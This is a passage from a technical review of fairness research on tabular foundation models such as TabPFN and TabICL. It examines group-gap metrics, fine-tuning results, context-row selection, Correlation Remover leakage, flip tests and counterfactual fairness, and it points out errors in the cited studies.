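Liu, Khalil and Goel also report that TabPFN is fairer than conventional models when labelled rows are scarce. For example, they describe its demographic parity difference as significantly lower on 500 rows of Adult, the census income dataset. But another of their experiments includes an undistorted sample of 500 Adult rows, on which TabPFN's difference was 0.16, compared with 0.12 for random forest and 0.13 for logistic regression. Together, the two results do not support a general advantage on small tables.

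### A model that barely predicts

The link between accuracy and selection rates is easiest to see in a model that has almost no accuracy to offer. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested six foundation models on nine datasets with sensitive features, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They ran each model zero-shot, meaning straight from context rows with no change to its weights, and then after several kinds of fine-tuning. The zero-shot averages were:

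| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrionBiX | 0.878 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| OrionMSP | 0.875 | 0.338 | 0.283 |
| TabICL | 0.874 | 0.290 | 0.317 |
| TabPFN | 0.871 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| TabDPT | 0.867 | 0.299 | 0.320 |
| Mitra | 0.690 | 0.019 | 0.059 |

Mitra's demographic parity difference was about a fifteenth of TabICL's. This may be because Mitra gave nearly everyone the same prediction, which is a simpler explanation than the trade-off between accuracy and equity that Tanna and colleagues describe. If a model barely separates people who will repay from people who won't, its predictions will also differ little between groups.

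Another column of their results makes this explanation more likely. The weighted F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate for each possible outcome, and weights the outcomes by how common they are. Consider a model that always predicts the more common outcome, and let $a$ be the share of people who have it. Its accuracy is $a$ and its weighted F1 is

$$a \times \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

A constant prediction with accuracy $a = 0.69$ has a weighted F1 of 0.56. Mitra's weighted F1 was 0.58, while TabICL's was 0.87, nearly the same as its accuracy. Mitra's scores are close to those of a constant prediction, though the comparison is approximate because the published figures are averages over datasets.

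One fine-tuning method raised Mitra's accuracy to 0.80, but the model's demographic parity difference also rose from 0.019 to 0.259, so the gap had been small only while the model predicted poorly.

Mitra's poor accuracy may be due to how the researchers set it up. On the three general benchmarks in the same study, it was right only 32% to 39% of the time, while random forest was right at least 83% of the time. The researchers ran the models through their own software library. *TabTune* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025), which describes the library, lists default settings that give Mitra a very small network, with two layers and a width of 64.

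Every comparison can include a baseline that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. This baseline has no gap on demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, and its accuracy is the share of people with that outcome. A small gap therefore means little if the model is only slightly more accurate than the baseline.

### Fine-tuning and its effect on gaps

Tanna and colleagues used two main kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights to fit the labelled rows. Meta-learning fine-tuning repeatedly splits those rows into context and query rows and trains the model to predict the query labels, which imitates how people use the model. They also tried a version of each that needs less computation, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

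Supervised fine-tuning cut TabICL's demographic parity difference from 0.290 to 0.055, but accuracy fell from 87% to 46%. Its equalized odds difference barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.323. Demographic parity can improve without equalized odds improving when a model selects qualified people more often in one group and unqualified people more often in the other, because the two effects can cancel in the overall selection rates. A user who checked only demographic parity would see a large improvement and miss the drop in accuracy.

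TabPFN appears to be the most stable model, as Tanna and colleagues say, but the evidence is questionable. Its rows for meta-learning and supervised fine-tuning are identical in all five columns, to four decimal places. Two different training methods are unlikely to produce identical results, and on the general benchmarks they gave TabPFN different accuracies, such as 88.4% and 87.0% on one suite. Someone may have copied a row by mistake, or one of the fine-tuning runs may not have worked as intended. Until this is resolved, the table supports at most one of the two results.

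After meta-learning, OrionBiX had the best combination of accuracy (0.874) and small gaps, with a demographic parity difference of 0.202. The result needs independent replication because Tanna and colleagues work at Lexsi Labs, which develops OrionBiX and OrionMSP. The same four researchers also wrote *Orion-MSP* (Bouadi, Seth and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OrionMSP. The version of meta-learning that takes less compute left OrionBiX with almost the same accuracy but a demographic parity difference of 0.315, so the improvement may also depend on details of the training run. Without fine-tuning, the company's two models had the largest demographic parity differences of the six models and, excluding Mitra, the smallest equalized odds differences.

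A version of the fairness table in *TabTune* adds two models. TabPFN-2.5 had 88% accuracy and a demographic parity difference of 0.307, the same difference as the older TabPFN. ContextTab, which also reads column names, had a much smaller difference of 0.208 with slightly lower accuracy, 86%, and was clearly not making constant predictions. But memory limits restricted ContextTab to smaller subsets of the benchmarks, so its average may not cover the same datasets as the others.

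These figures can't be compared with those of Kenfack and colleagues. TabPFN-2.5 has a demographic parity difference of about 0.31 in one study and 0.10 to 0.12 in the other, presumably because the datasets and groups differ. The studies also seem to calculate the equalized odds difference differently. Under Kenfack and colleagues' definition, it can never be smaller than the equal opportunity difference, but it is smaller in nearly every row of Tanna and colleagues' table. Tanna and colleagues may have averaged the gaps in true and false positive rates.

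Neither version of the table includes a conventional model, so the fine-tuning study can compare foundation models' gaps with each other but not with those of boosted trees on these datasets.

### Accuracy-fairness frontiers

When one model is more accurate and another has a smaller gap, a researcher can plot the models with accuracy on one axis and the gap on the other. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the accuracy-fairness frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

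A single model can produce many points on this plot. The model in the first loan example classifies 164 of 200 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.82, with a demographic parity difference of 0.22. A lender that refuses everyone is correct for 120 of the 200, an accuracy of 0.60, with a difference of zero. If the lender follows the model for a random half of applicants and refuses the rest, it can expect an accuracy of 0.71 and a difference of 0.11. By changing the share of applicants for whom it follows the model, the lender can reach any point on the line between the first two results.

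This crude method is enough to change the reading of the ACS results. Suppose a user follows TabICLv2 for a random 88% of people and gives everyone else the more common outcome. The expected demographic parity difference falls from 0.120 to 0.106, the same as for k-nearest neighbours. The more common of two outcomes is right at least half the time, so average accuracy is at least

$$0.88 \times 0.771 + 0.12 \times 0.5 \approx 0.738$$

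That is still above the 0.716 of k-nearest neighbours. The same calculation works against the other conventional models:

| Conventional model | Its demographic parity difference | Its accuracy | TabICLv2's minimum accuracy at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.106 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| Logistic regression | 0.107 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Random forest | 0.113 | 0.745 | 0.755 |
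| XGBoost | 0.116 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

On these averages, randomly ignoring some of TabICLv2's predictions can reduce its gap to that of any conventional model and still leave it more accurate. Nobody should do this in practice, but it shows that TabICLv2's slightly larger gap is a poor reason to prefer a conventional model.

Separate thresholds for each group usually lose less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on the same five ACS problems, with four racial groups as the sensitive feature. For each problem they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of model type and fairness method with 50 random settings each. They took the model with the most accurate underlying scores, set a limit on the equalized odds difference, and searched for the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy within that limit. Repeating this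 for many limits produced a curve. The curve from that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models.

Hundreds of earlier papers had claimed to improve on group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt trace many of these claims to two errors. Some papers compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better model could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Others compared a method that allowed a small remaining gap with thresholds that allowed none, and a looser limit reduces accuracy less. To make models comparable, Cruz and Hardt use a method they call unprocessing. They take a model already adjusted for fairness and reset its group thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good its underlying scores are. Computing time can also distort comparisons. One of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to fit as plain boosted trees, which may be why some adjusted models were more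 accurate than unadjusted ones.

Those experiments included no tabular foundation models. Kenfack and colleagues plot frontiers of accuracy against fairness, but they show TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 only with their ordinary predictions. They show their own model, FairTFM, which they pretrained to suppress information about the sensitive feature, at many levels of accuracy. On the ACS tasks, one version of FairTFM dominates logistic regression on accuracy and demographic parity, with an accuracy of 0.729 and a demographic parity difference of 0.077. It is unknown whether this version also beats TabPFN-2.5 with adjusted thresholds.

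The result of such a comparison can also depend on how accuracy is measured. On the 12 other tasks, Kenfack and colleagues applied exponentiated gradient, which refits a model under a fairness constraint, to XGBoost. This reduced XGBoost's demographic parity difference from 0.100 to 0.062 and its accuracy only from 0.780 to 0.777. FairTFM had a smaller difference, 0.049, but a lower accuracy, 0.752, so neither method was better on both measures. They also report AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the positive outcome than to a random person without it. FairTFM's AUC was much higher, at 0.803 compared with 0.695. Exponentiated gradient combines several yes-or-no classifiers at random, which makes its scores coarse. This matters to a lender that sets interest rates from the scores, but much less to one that only approves or refuses loans.

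In the constrained XGBoost runs, the measured demographic parity difference stayed between 0.062 and 0.072, even though the permitted gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. A limit of 0.90 should allow almost any model, including the original one, which had a difference of 0.100. Raising the limit apparently did not loosen the constraint, so these runs do not trace a real frontier.

### Comparing adjusted and unadjusted models

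A short workshop paper shows how easily an unequal comparison can produce a striking result. Schiffman (2025), in *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?*, compared TabPFN with three conventional models on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Schiffman then adjusted the threshold for each group to bring its true positive rate close to the overall rate. These are the results on Adult, where the groups are men and women:

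| Model | Accuracy before | Equal opportunity difference before | Accuracy after | Equal opportunity difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.874 | 0.084 | 0.861 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.088 | 0.843 | 0.032 |
| TabPFN | 0.859 | 0.099 | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | 0.852 | 0.102 | 0.836 | 0.029 |

The abstract reports a "3.4-fold degradation" for TabPFN, but this figure compares TabPFN's gap before adjustment (0.099) with logistic regression's gap after adjustment (0.029). The reverse comparison would make logistic regression's gap about four times TabPFN's (0.102 against 0.025). These large ratios come from the adjustment, which reduced the gap for both models. When both are adjusted, TabPFN has the smaller gap (0.025 against 0.029) and is also more accurate.

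Schiffman has evidence for the more modest claim that pretraining gives no automatic advantage in fairness. CatBoost was more accurate than TabPFN and had a smaller gap, before and after adjustment. None of the differences between unadjusted models was statistically significant. Schiffman takes this to confirm that no model is inherently fairer, but the tests compared only five splits of each dataset, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

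The other two datasets are less informative. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 applicants, the adjustment increased CatBoost's gap from 0.053 to 0.072. On COMPAS, the unadjusted gaps ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. At 0.87, a model flags nearly all the reoffenders in one group and hardly any in another. ProPublica's error rates for the actual COMPAS score imply a gap of only about 0.20 between Black and white defendants. Schiffman does not explain why the models' gaps are so much larger, but it could be because they include racial groups with only a few members.

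### Holding the threshold and the group column fixed

Even two unadjusted models may not be comparable at the same threshold. Halving every score in the first loan example, so that 0.8 becomes 0.4, would leave the ranking of applicants unchanged. But at a threshold of 0.5 the lender would then approve nobody, and the demographic parity difference would drop from 0.22 to zero. If the lender can fund a fixed number of loans, a fair comparison uses each model to select that many applicants. If the lender bases the threshold on the costs of default, both models should use the same one, but only after a check that their scores are calibrated.

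Access to the sensitive feature needs the same care, because deleting that feature can shrink a gap, as it did in the weekly hours example. If a researcher gave it to a boosted-tree model but not to TabPFN, the resulting difference could look like an effect of pretraining. Tanna and colleagues do not state whether their models saw the sensitive features.

Group thresholds also require the decision-maker to know each person's group at the time of the decision, even if the model never uses it. Kenfack and colleagues assumed that group membership would be missing for query rows. A lender that does not record gender could not use Schiffman's adjusted models, so those models' small gaps are the wrong standard for judging TabPFN-2.5 or TabICLv2 in that setting.

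## Experiments that change the rows the model reads

The benchmark comparisons changed the model and kept the people the same. With a tabular foundation model, researchers can instead keep the weights fixed, change the context rows and score the same query rows again. Any large change in a group gap must then come from the context rows. Researchers can vary the data for boosted trees too, but they have to fit a new model each time.

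The main study of this kind is *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025), published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. It used TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which were trained on artificial tables, and TabDPT, which was trained on real ones. Five of its eight datasets were ACS tasks for Alabama. The other three were a health survey with diabetes diagnoses, German Credit, and CelebA, which lists the facial attributes of people in photographs and whether annotators found them attractive.

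The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset and divided the rest into five parts. Each part served once as the query rows while the other four supplied the context, and they repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds. These are the average demographic parity differences for TabPFNv2 under four ways of preparing the rows:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Random rows | Balanced groups | Uncertain rows | Correlation Remover |
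|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | gender | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.268 |
| ACSEmployment | gender | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | gender | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| ACSTravelTime | gender | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| ACSMobility | gender | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| Diabetes | race | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| German Credit | age | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.118 |
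| CelebA | gender | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.100 | 0.132 |

Without any special preparation, none of the three models had consistently smaller gaps than the others. TabDPT's gaps were often similar to those of the other two models, or smaller, even though it might have been expected to learn social biases from the real tables used in its pretraining.

### Equal numbers from each group

The simplest change is to drop context rows at random from the larger group until both groups have the same number. This barely helped, since the demographic parity difference fell by little more than 0.001 at most on three datasets and rose slightly on four.

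This is partly because the six datasets that used gender already had similar numbers of men and women, so there was little to balance. In ACSIncome, the larger group made up only about 53% of the data.

But balancing has a more basic weakness. It changes the sizes of the groups but not their base rates. Suppose a lender has 1,000 context rows from group A, 500 of them for repaid loans, and 200 from group B, 60 of them for repaid loans. If it keeps a random 200 rows from group A, about 100 will be for repaid loans, so the base rates will still be about 0.50 and 0.30, and an accurate model will still reproduce the difference. The lender will also have discarded 800 rows without learning anything more about group B.

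### Rows that do not reveal the group

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji had more success using context rows whose sensitive feature is hard to predict from the other columns. If the context contains few examples of typical men and women, the model should be less able to link patterns typical of either gender to the outcome.

To find such rows, they trained a classifier to predict the group, using half of the data they had set aside. They used the other half to see how far off it tended to be. If the classifier gives someone a probability $p$ of belonging to group B, its error is $1-p$ if the person is in group B and $p$ if the person is in group A. The researchers found the limit $\tau$ that 95% of these errors stayed within. A context row then counts as uncertain if neither group can be ruled out, which means that

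$$1 - \tau \le p \le \tau$$

With a limit of 0.8, the lender would keep a row with $p = 0.6$ and drop one with $p = 0.9$. This way of setting the limit is called conformal prediction.

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji adjust the 95% to trade accuracy against fairness. They write that permitting a smaller share of errors outside the limit drops more rows, but under their formulas a smaller share raises $\tau$, which widens the band and keeps more rows. Anyone who reuses the method should check the code to see which way the setting works.

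The "uncertain rows" column of the table shows the results when TabPFN served as the group classifier. The gap shrank on seven of the eight datasets, and accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. On Adult, in a separate test that also included language models, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.170 to 0.055, and accuracy fell by nearly four points.

The improvement is less consistent across fairness measures than the abstract claims. Most of it comes from ACSIncome, CelebA and ACSTravelTime. On German Credit the gap fell by 0.005, while its standard deviation between runs was about 0.03. The equal opportunity difference shrank on only five of the eight datasets, and on ACSPublicCoverage it grew from 0.051 to 0.078. The researchers suggest that datasets with small initial gaps need a stricter setting.

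ACSPublicCoverage is also a warning about the reasoning behind the method. With random context rows, TabPFN could predict a person's gender from the other columns 91% of the time. With uncertain rows this fell to 43%, the largest drop in the study, yet the demographic parity difference rose slightly and accuracy fell by three points. So a context can make the group much harder to predict without making the gap any smaller. (Guessing the larger group for everyone would have been right about 58% of the time, so the selected rows seem to have misled the model about gender rather than merely told it less.)

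The method can also have almost no effect. On ACSMobility, TabPFN predicted gender correctly 68% of the time both before and after the selection. This is probably because the classifier's gender predictions were uncertain for nearly every row, so the selection kept nearly all of them.

The model may lose calibration as well as accuracy. When base rates stay the same, a calibrated model must lose some calibration to shrink the gap in average scores. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji did not measure this loss, but a lender that sets interest rates from the scores would need to.

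### How many context rows the model gets

Selecting rows also leaves the model with fewer rows, which alone could change the gaps. The researchers therefore varied TabPFN's context from 100 to 5,000 rows. Accuracy rose substantially, especially at the small sizes, while gaps rose slightly at first and levelled off beyond about 700 rows. Selecting uncertain rows gave the smallest gaps at every size, so the benefit did not come just from having fewer rows.

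The early rise fits the earlier finding that a model with little predictive power tends to have a small gap in selection rates. A lender that tested a model with 100 context rows and then deployed it with 5,000 could therefore underestimate the gap. For other tables, even 700 rows may not be enough, because a group that makes up 5% of the context would have only 35 members among them.

Liu, Khalil and Goel also varied dataset size in their study of TabPFN, using 500, 1,000, 10,000 and all available rows of Adult and of Law, a dataset about law students. They report that the equalized odds difference rose moderately on Adult and fluctuated slightly on Law. However, they never gave TabPFN more than 5,000 context rows, so the model read a random 5,000 in both the 10,000-row and full-dataset settings. For TabPFN without fine-tuning, those two settings therefore differ only by chance.

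### An adjustment that put the group back

The last column of the table shows a method that was supposed to reduce gaps and nearly doubled the one on ACSIncome. Correlation Remover is a tool in the Fairlearn library that adjusts every other column so that it no longer correlates with the sensitive feature. For a column $z$ and a group coded $s = 0$ or $s = 1$, it computes

$$z^* = z - w\,(s - \bar{s})$$

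where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ and $w$ is the slope from a linear regression of the column on the group. The tool then deletes the group column.

Take a column that is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, and suppose the two groups are the same size. If 60% of group A and 50% of group B own a home, the slope is −0.10, so the tool subtracts 0.05 from every value in group A and adds 0.05 to every value in group B:

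| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, after adjustment | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Not a homeowner, after adjustment | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Group average | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The adjustment makes the group averages equal and the correlation exactly zero. But the column now has four possible values instead of two, and each occurs in only one group, so home ownership has gone from a weak clue about someone's group to revealing it with certainty.

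A logistic regression can't easily exploit this because it only adds up weighted columns, and any weighted sum of the adjusted columns has the same average in both groups. A model that can treat 0.95 and 1.05 as different categories can exploit it more easily. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* warns that nonlinear relationships may remain after the adjustment and recommends the tool mainly for linear models.

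Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji applied the adjustment to both the context rows and the query rows, then asked the models to predict the sensitive feature. TabPFN was right 100% of the time on all eight datasets, and TabICL at least 99.9% of the time. Before the adjustment, TabPFN had been right 77% of the time on ACSIncome. The context rows show which adjusted values go with which group, and every query row contains the same pattern. Adjusting a query row also requires knowing that person's group, so the adjustment in effect encoded the group column in all the others.

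On ACSIncome, TabPFN seems to have used the recovered information. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 80.8% to 81.4%, while the demographic parity difference increased from 0.142 to 0.268 and the equal opportunity difference from 0.055 to 0.274.

In the first of these changes, the gap between the selection rates of men and women grew from about 14 percentage points before the adjustment to 27 after it. The paper's text gives these figures as 0.14% and 0.26%, but this is a mistake in the units. The table lists 14.21 and 26.81, and an appendix explains that the researchers multiplied all the gaps by 100. The table also appears to report the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, although the appendix defines it as their sum. After the adjustment, the equal opportunity and equalized odds differences on ACSIncome are both 27.35, which could be true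 of a sum only if the false positive gap were zero.

The demographic parity difference grew clearly on four datasets, hardly changed on ACSTravelTime and shrank a little on the other three, even though the models could recover the group on all eight. Group membership changes the predictions only if it adds information about the outcome that the other columns lack.

Correlation Remover can worsen fairness in conventional models as well as tabular foundation models. In their later 132-task study, Kenfack and colleagues tested it on ACSIncome and found that it severely worsened fairness with XGBoost. It worked best with logistic regression, which is consistent with Fairlearn's warning.

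An auditor would have found the problem by running the quick proxy check with the group column as the target. An auditor who checked only the correlations would have concluded that the adjustment had worked perfectly.

### Adjusting only the context rows

The fix is to adjust only the context rows. The context still contains the trace, but a query row keeps its ordinary home ownership value of 0 or 1, which gives no sign of the adjustment. On ACSIncome, TabPFN's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 54%, about what it would get by guessing the same gender for everyone. For both TabPFN and TabICL, gaps on that task became smaller than with no adjustment. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji recommend this version, which also doesn't require the lender to know an applicant's group.

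But they show the effect on gaps only for ACSIncome, and the repair has a drawback. Suppose group A works 40 hours a week on average and group B works 24, so the tool subtracts 8 hours from everyone in group A and adds 8 to everyone in group B. An applicant who works 40 hours now resembles context rows from people in group A who worked 48 hours and people in group B who worked 32. How much this matters depends on the table, so a lender would have to test the repaired version on its own data too.

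### A column whose meaning reverses

Liu, Khalil and Goel changed the rows to test whether pretraining on tables generated from causal graphs makes TabPFN less likely to rely on misleading patterns. They compared TabPFN and a fine-tuned copy with three conventional models on the Heart, Bank, Law and Adult datasets, averaging results over five runs.

In one experiment they added an artificial column to each dataset. In the labelled rows, its average was 1 for people with the positive outcome and 0 for everyone else, with random noise on top. In the test rows, the average for people with the positive outcome changed to −1, while everyone else stayed at 0. A model that had learned to trust the column would now mistake positive cases for negative ones. These are the accuracies after the reversal:

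| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Bank | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Adult | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Law | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Liu, Khalil and Goel conclude that causal pretraining made TabPFN robust to the false column. Heart supports this strongly and Bank a little.

After the reversal, all four models were close to 76% accurate on Adult. A model could reach that accuracy while missing every high earner, because about 76% of the people in Adult earn \$50,000 or less and the reversal did not affect their values. TabPFN's demographic parity difference on Adult was only 0.05 after the reversal, compared with 0.16 in a run on 500 undistorted rows, probably because it predicted high earnings for very few people.

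On the Law dataset, TabPFN did far worse than random forest. The researchers attribute this to extreme imbalance in the data. Most of the students pass the bar exam, so if passing was the positive outcome, the reversal affected nearly everyone.

The experiment also can't show that causal pretraining was responsible for TabPFN's better results, because TabPFN differs from a random forest in many other ways. To isolate the cause, someone would have to pretrain the same network on tables without a causal structure and repeat the test.

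### The accuracy on Heart

The evidence for robustness comes mainly from the Heart dataset, where TabPFN's accuracy of 0.96 on the undistorted data was doubtful. The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), which lists 303 patients and 13 input columns.

Other researchers report much lower accuracy. Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, tested 12 tuned models on a cleaned version of the 303 rows, using 25 separate test sets. The best model, CatBoost, reached 0.844. The studies reviewed in *Grey wolf optimized neural network with hybrid feature extraction* reached between 0.70 and 0.89. None of these results is for TabPFN, but the 12 models were quite different and all scored between 0.81 and 0.85, so a score of 0.96 would be very surprising.

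The pattern across models offers a clue:

| Model | Liu, Khalil and Goel | Mohiuddin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.826 |
| TabPFN | 0.96 | not tested |

The two studies agree on logistic regression but disagree on random forest. Repeated rows would produce this pattern, because a flexible model like random forest can match copies of the same patient, while a logistic regression with 13 columns can't memorise individual patients.

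Some files in circulation contain repeated patients. *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction* describes a heart dataset from the website Kaggle with the same number of input columns and 1,025 rows. A data profile on a personal website, *Dataset statistics*, reports 302 duplicate rows in a heart file of that size. Simmons (2021), in a thesis on popular heart disease datasets, found duplicates and coding errors that had weakened published models. Nobody has confirmed that Liu, Khalil and Goel used such a file, but using one would also explain how they drew subsets of 500 rows.

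Repeated rows would also undermine the result about the false column. Two copies of a patient agree on all 13 real columns, so a model that matches copies could get the label right whatever the false column contained. TabPFN would then look resistant to misleading patterns when it was only finding duplicates.

### Leaving people out of the context

In their other experiment, Liu, Khalil and Goel removed 70% of the people in a chosen subgroup from the labelled rows, to imitate people who avoid being recorded. They compared models that read 500 of the remaining rows with models that read 500 rows from the undistorted data. The arrows in this table run from the undistorted rows to the distorted ones:

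| Dataset | Subgroup mostly removed | TabPFN, demographic parity difference | TabPFN, equalized odds difference | Random forest, equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | women with high cholesterol | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| Bank | middle-aged and older people with high incomes | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.39 |
| Law | minority students with high admission test scores | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.23 |
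| Adult | women with long working hours | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.33 |

On Adult, the distortion worsened every measure, and TabPFN's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.81. On Bank and Law, the gaps became smaller. That is odd if under-representation causes unfairness, and chance may partly explain it. With so few rows, an equalized odds difference can depend on a few people. If only 20 people in a group have the negative outcome, the standard error of that group's false positive rate can be as high as 0.11. The paper also does not state whether the distorted and undistorted versions were tested on the same people.

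The researchers write that TabPFN had the lowest equalized odds difference on Law, but their table lists 0.33 for TabPFN, 0.27 for logistic regression and 0.23 for random forest. Their overall conclusion is more cautious and fits these numbers better. They found that causal pretraining improved fairness at most slightly and inconsistently when people were missing from the data, possibly because no pretraining can make up for missing data about a subgroup.

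When people are missing from the data, the harm depends on why they are missing. Suppose the full data include 20 women who work long hours, 10 of whom have high incomes. If 14 of the 20 drop out at random, about 3 of the remaining 6 will have high incomes. The model has less data on women who work long hours, but the share with high incomes is still about 50%. If 7 of the 10 high earners drop out instead, only 3 of the remaining 13 women, or 23%, have high incomes, and the model will underestimate how likely women who work long hours are to have high incomes.

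The context rows would look the same in the second case as in a world where women with long hours really do earn less. Liu, Khalil and Goel say that removal depended on the outcome as well as the columns, but they define the subgroups they list by columns alone, so it is unclear which case their results represent. To find out which case applies, a lender has to look outside the table, for example by following up some of the people missing from it.

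### Auditing the rows together with the model

TabPFN's demographic parity difference on ACSIncome was 0.089, 0.142 or 0.268 with the same weights, depending only on how the researchers prepared the context rows. Its accuracy was between 80% and 82% in all three cases, so a company that monitored only accuracy would have missed the changes in demographic parity. An audit result therefore applies only to the model with the context rows and processing used in the audit, and new rows require a new audit.

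When Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji used random rows on ACSIncome, the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.013 between runs, partly because the query rows also changed. In a table of this size, replacing some rows with others from the same source will usually change the gap only slightly. A new filter, a new branch of the bank or a new way of preparing columns could change it much more.

Repeating the audit takes little work because there is nothing to retrain, and the lender can make it more sensitive by scoring the same test applicants with the old and the new context. This requires keeping the old context rows. Suppose that among 1,000 test applicants from group B, the new rows turn 25 approvals into refusals and 5 refusals into approvals. The group's selection rate falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the change is very unlikely to be chance. If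 the lender had instead tested the new context on a fresh sample of 1,000 people, with a selection rate of about 30%, the standard error of the change would have been about 2 points, and the same fall could easily have been chance.

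## Tests of whether the model uses the sensitive feature

A model can produce a gap between groups with or without using the sensitive feature. When a lender's model approves fewer people from group B, the group column may be lowering their scores, or the whole gap may come from income and education. Auditors can investigate the cause by changing the model's inputs or examining the numbers inside the network.

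### The flip test

The simplest test changes only the sensitive feature of a query row. The auditor scores an applicant from group B, changes the group to A and scores the row again. If the score rises from 0.46 to 0.54, the model uses the group column for that applicant. With a tabular foundation model, the context rows stay the same, and the test needs only one more forward pass.

A result of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B hold a degree, and a model scores everyone with a degree 0.7 and everyone else 0.2. Flipping the group changes no scores, but the average score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 in group A and 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35 in group B. The flip test shows only that the group column did not cause this gap directly.

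Flipping can also create rows unlike any real person, such as a man with a record of pregnancy, and a model's scores for such rows may mean little. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids this by matching people across groups with optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference between partners. People whose decision differs from their partner's form the "flipset", and the method ranks the columns most associated with the model's behaviour on that set.

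In the degree example, with 100 people per group, the best pairing matches 30 pairs in which both people hold a degree and 40 in which neither does. In the other 30 pairs, only the person from group A has a degree. With a threshold of 0.5, the two people in each of those 30 pairs get different decisions, so this method finds the gap that the plain flip missed and points to the degree column. It uses no causal information, so it can't show why fewer people in group B have degrees.

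### Flipping the column or deleting it

An auditor could instead delete the group column. With a tabular foundation model, that means removing it from both the context rows and the query row, so the model may start to rely on other columns.

The two tests can give very different results. In the earlier weekly hours example, hours help predict the outcome only by indicating the group, so an accurate model that has the group column gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B 0.3. Flipping the group value moves every score by 0.20, which is the whole gap. Deleting the column from all rows only narrowed the gap to 0.128. An auditor who took that drop of 0.072 as the column's contribution would underestimate the contribution by nearly two thirds. Deletion also lets a lender pass any flip test automatically, because no column remains to flip.

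A third option is to keep the group column in the context rows, score each applicant once as a member of each group, and average the two scores. In this example everyone gets 0.4 and the gap disappears. The model doesn't use hours as a proxy here because the context rows still show that repayment depends on the group rather than on hours. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) found that averaging removed more of the sensitive feature's effect than deletion on synthetic data, although deletion did slightly better on Adult. Averaging would not change the gap in the degree example.

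### Counterfactual fairness

A flip test holds an applicant's degree, income and job fixed, even though these might have been different if the applicant had belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, accounts for those changes. It requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that calculate each column's value from its causes and an unexplained remainder.

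Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give the example of a tax office that predicts fraud from income, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that

$$\text{income} = 0.5 + 0.2N + U$$

where $N$ is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and $U$ stands for everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The test has three steps:

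1. Work out Bob's remainder, which is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Change his nationality to immigrant.
3. Recalculate his income with the same remainder, which gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The model treats Bob fairly if it makes the same prediction for an immigrant with an income of 0.7 as it does for him. A flip test would have kept his income at 0.9. In general, a prediction $\hat Y$ is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with columns $x$ and group $g$, and for every other group $g'$,

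$$P(\hat Y_{G \leftarrow g} = y \mid x, g) = P(\hat Y_{G \leftarrow g'} = y \mid x, g)$$

The subscript means that the group has the given value and its effects have carried through to the other columns.

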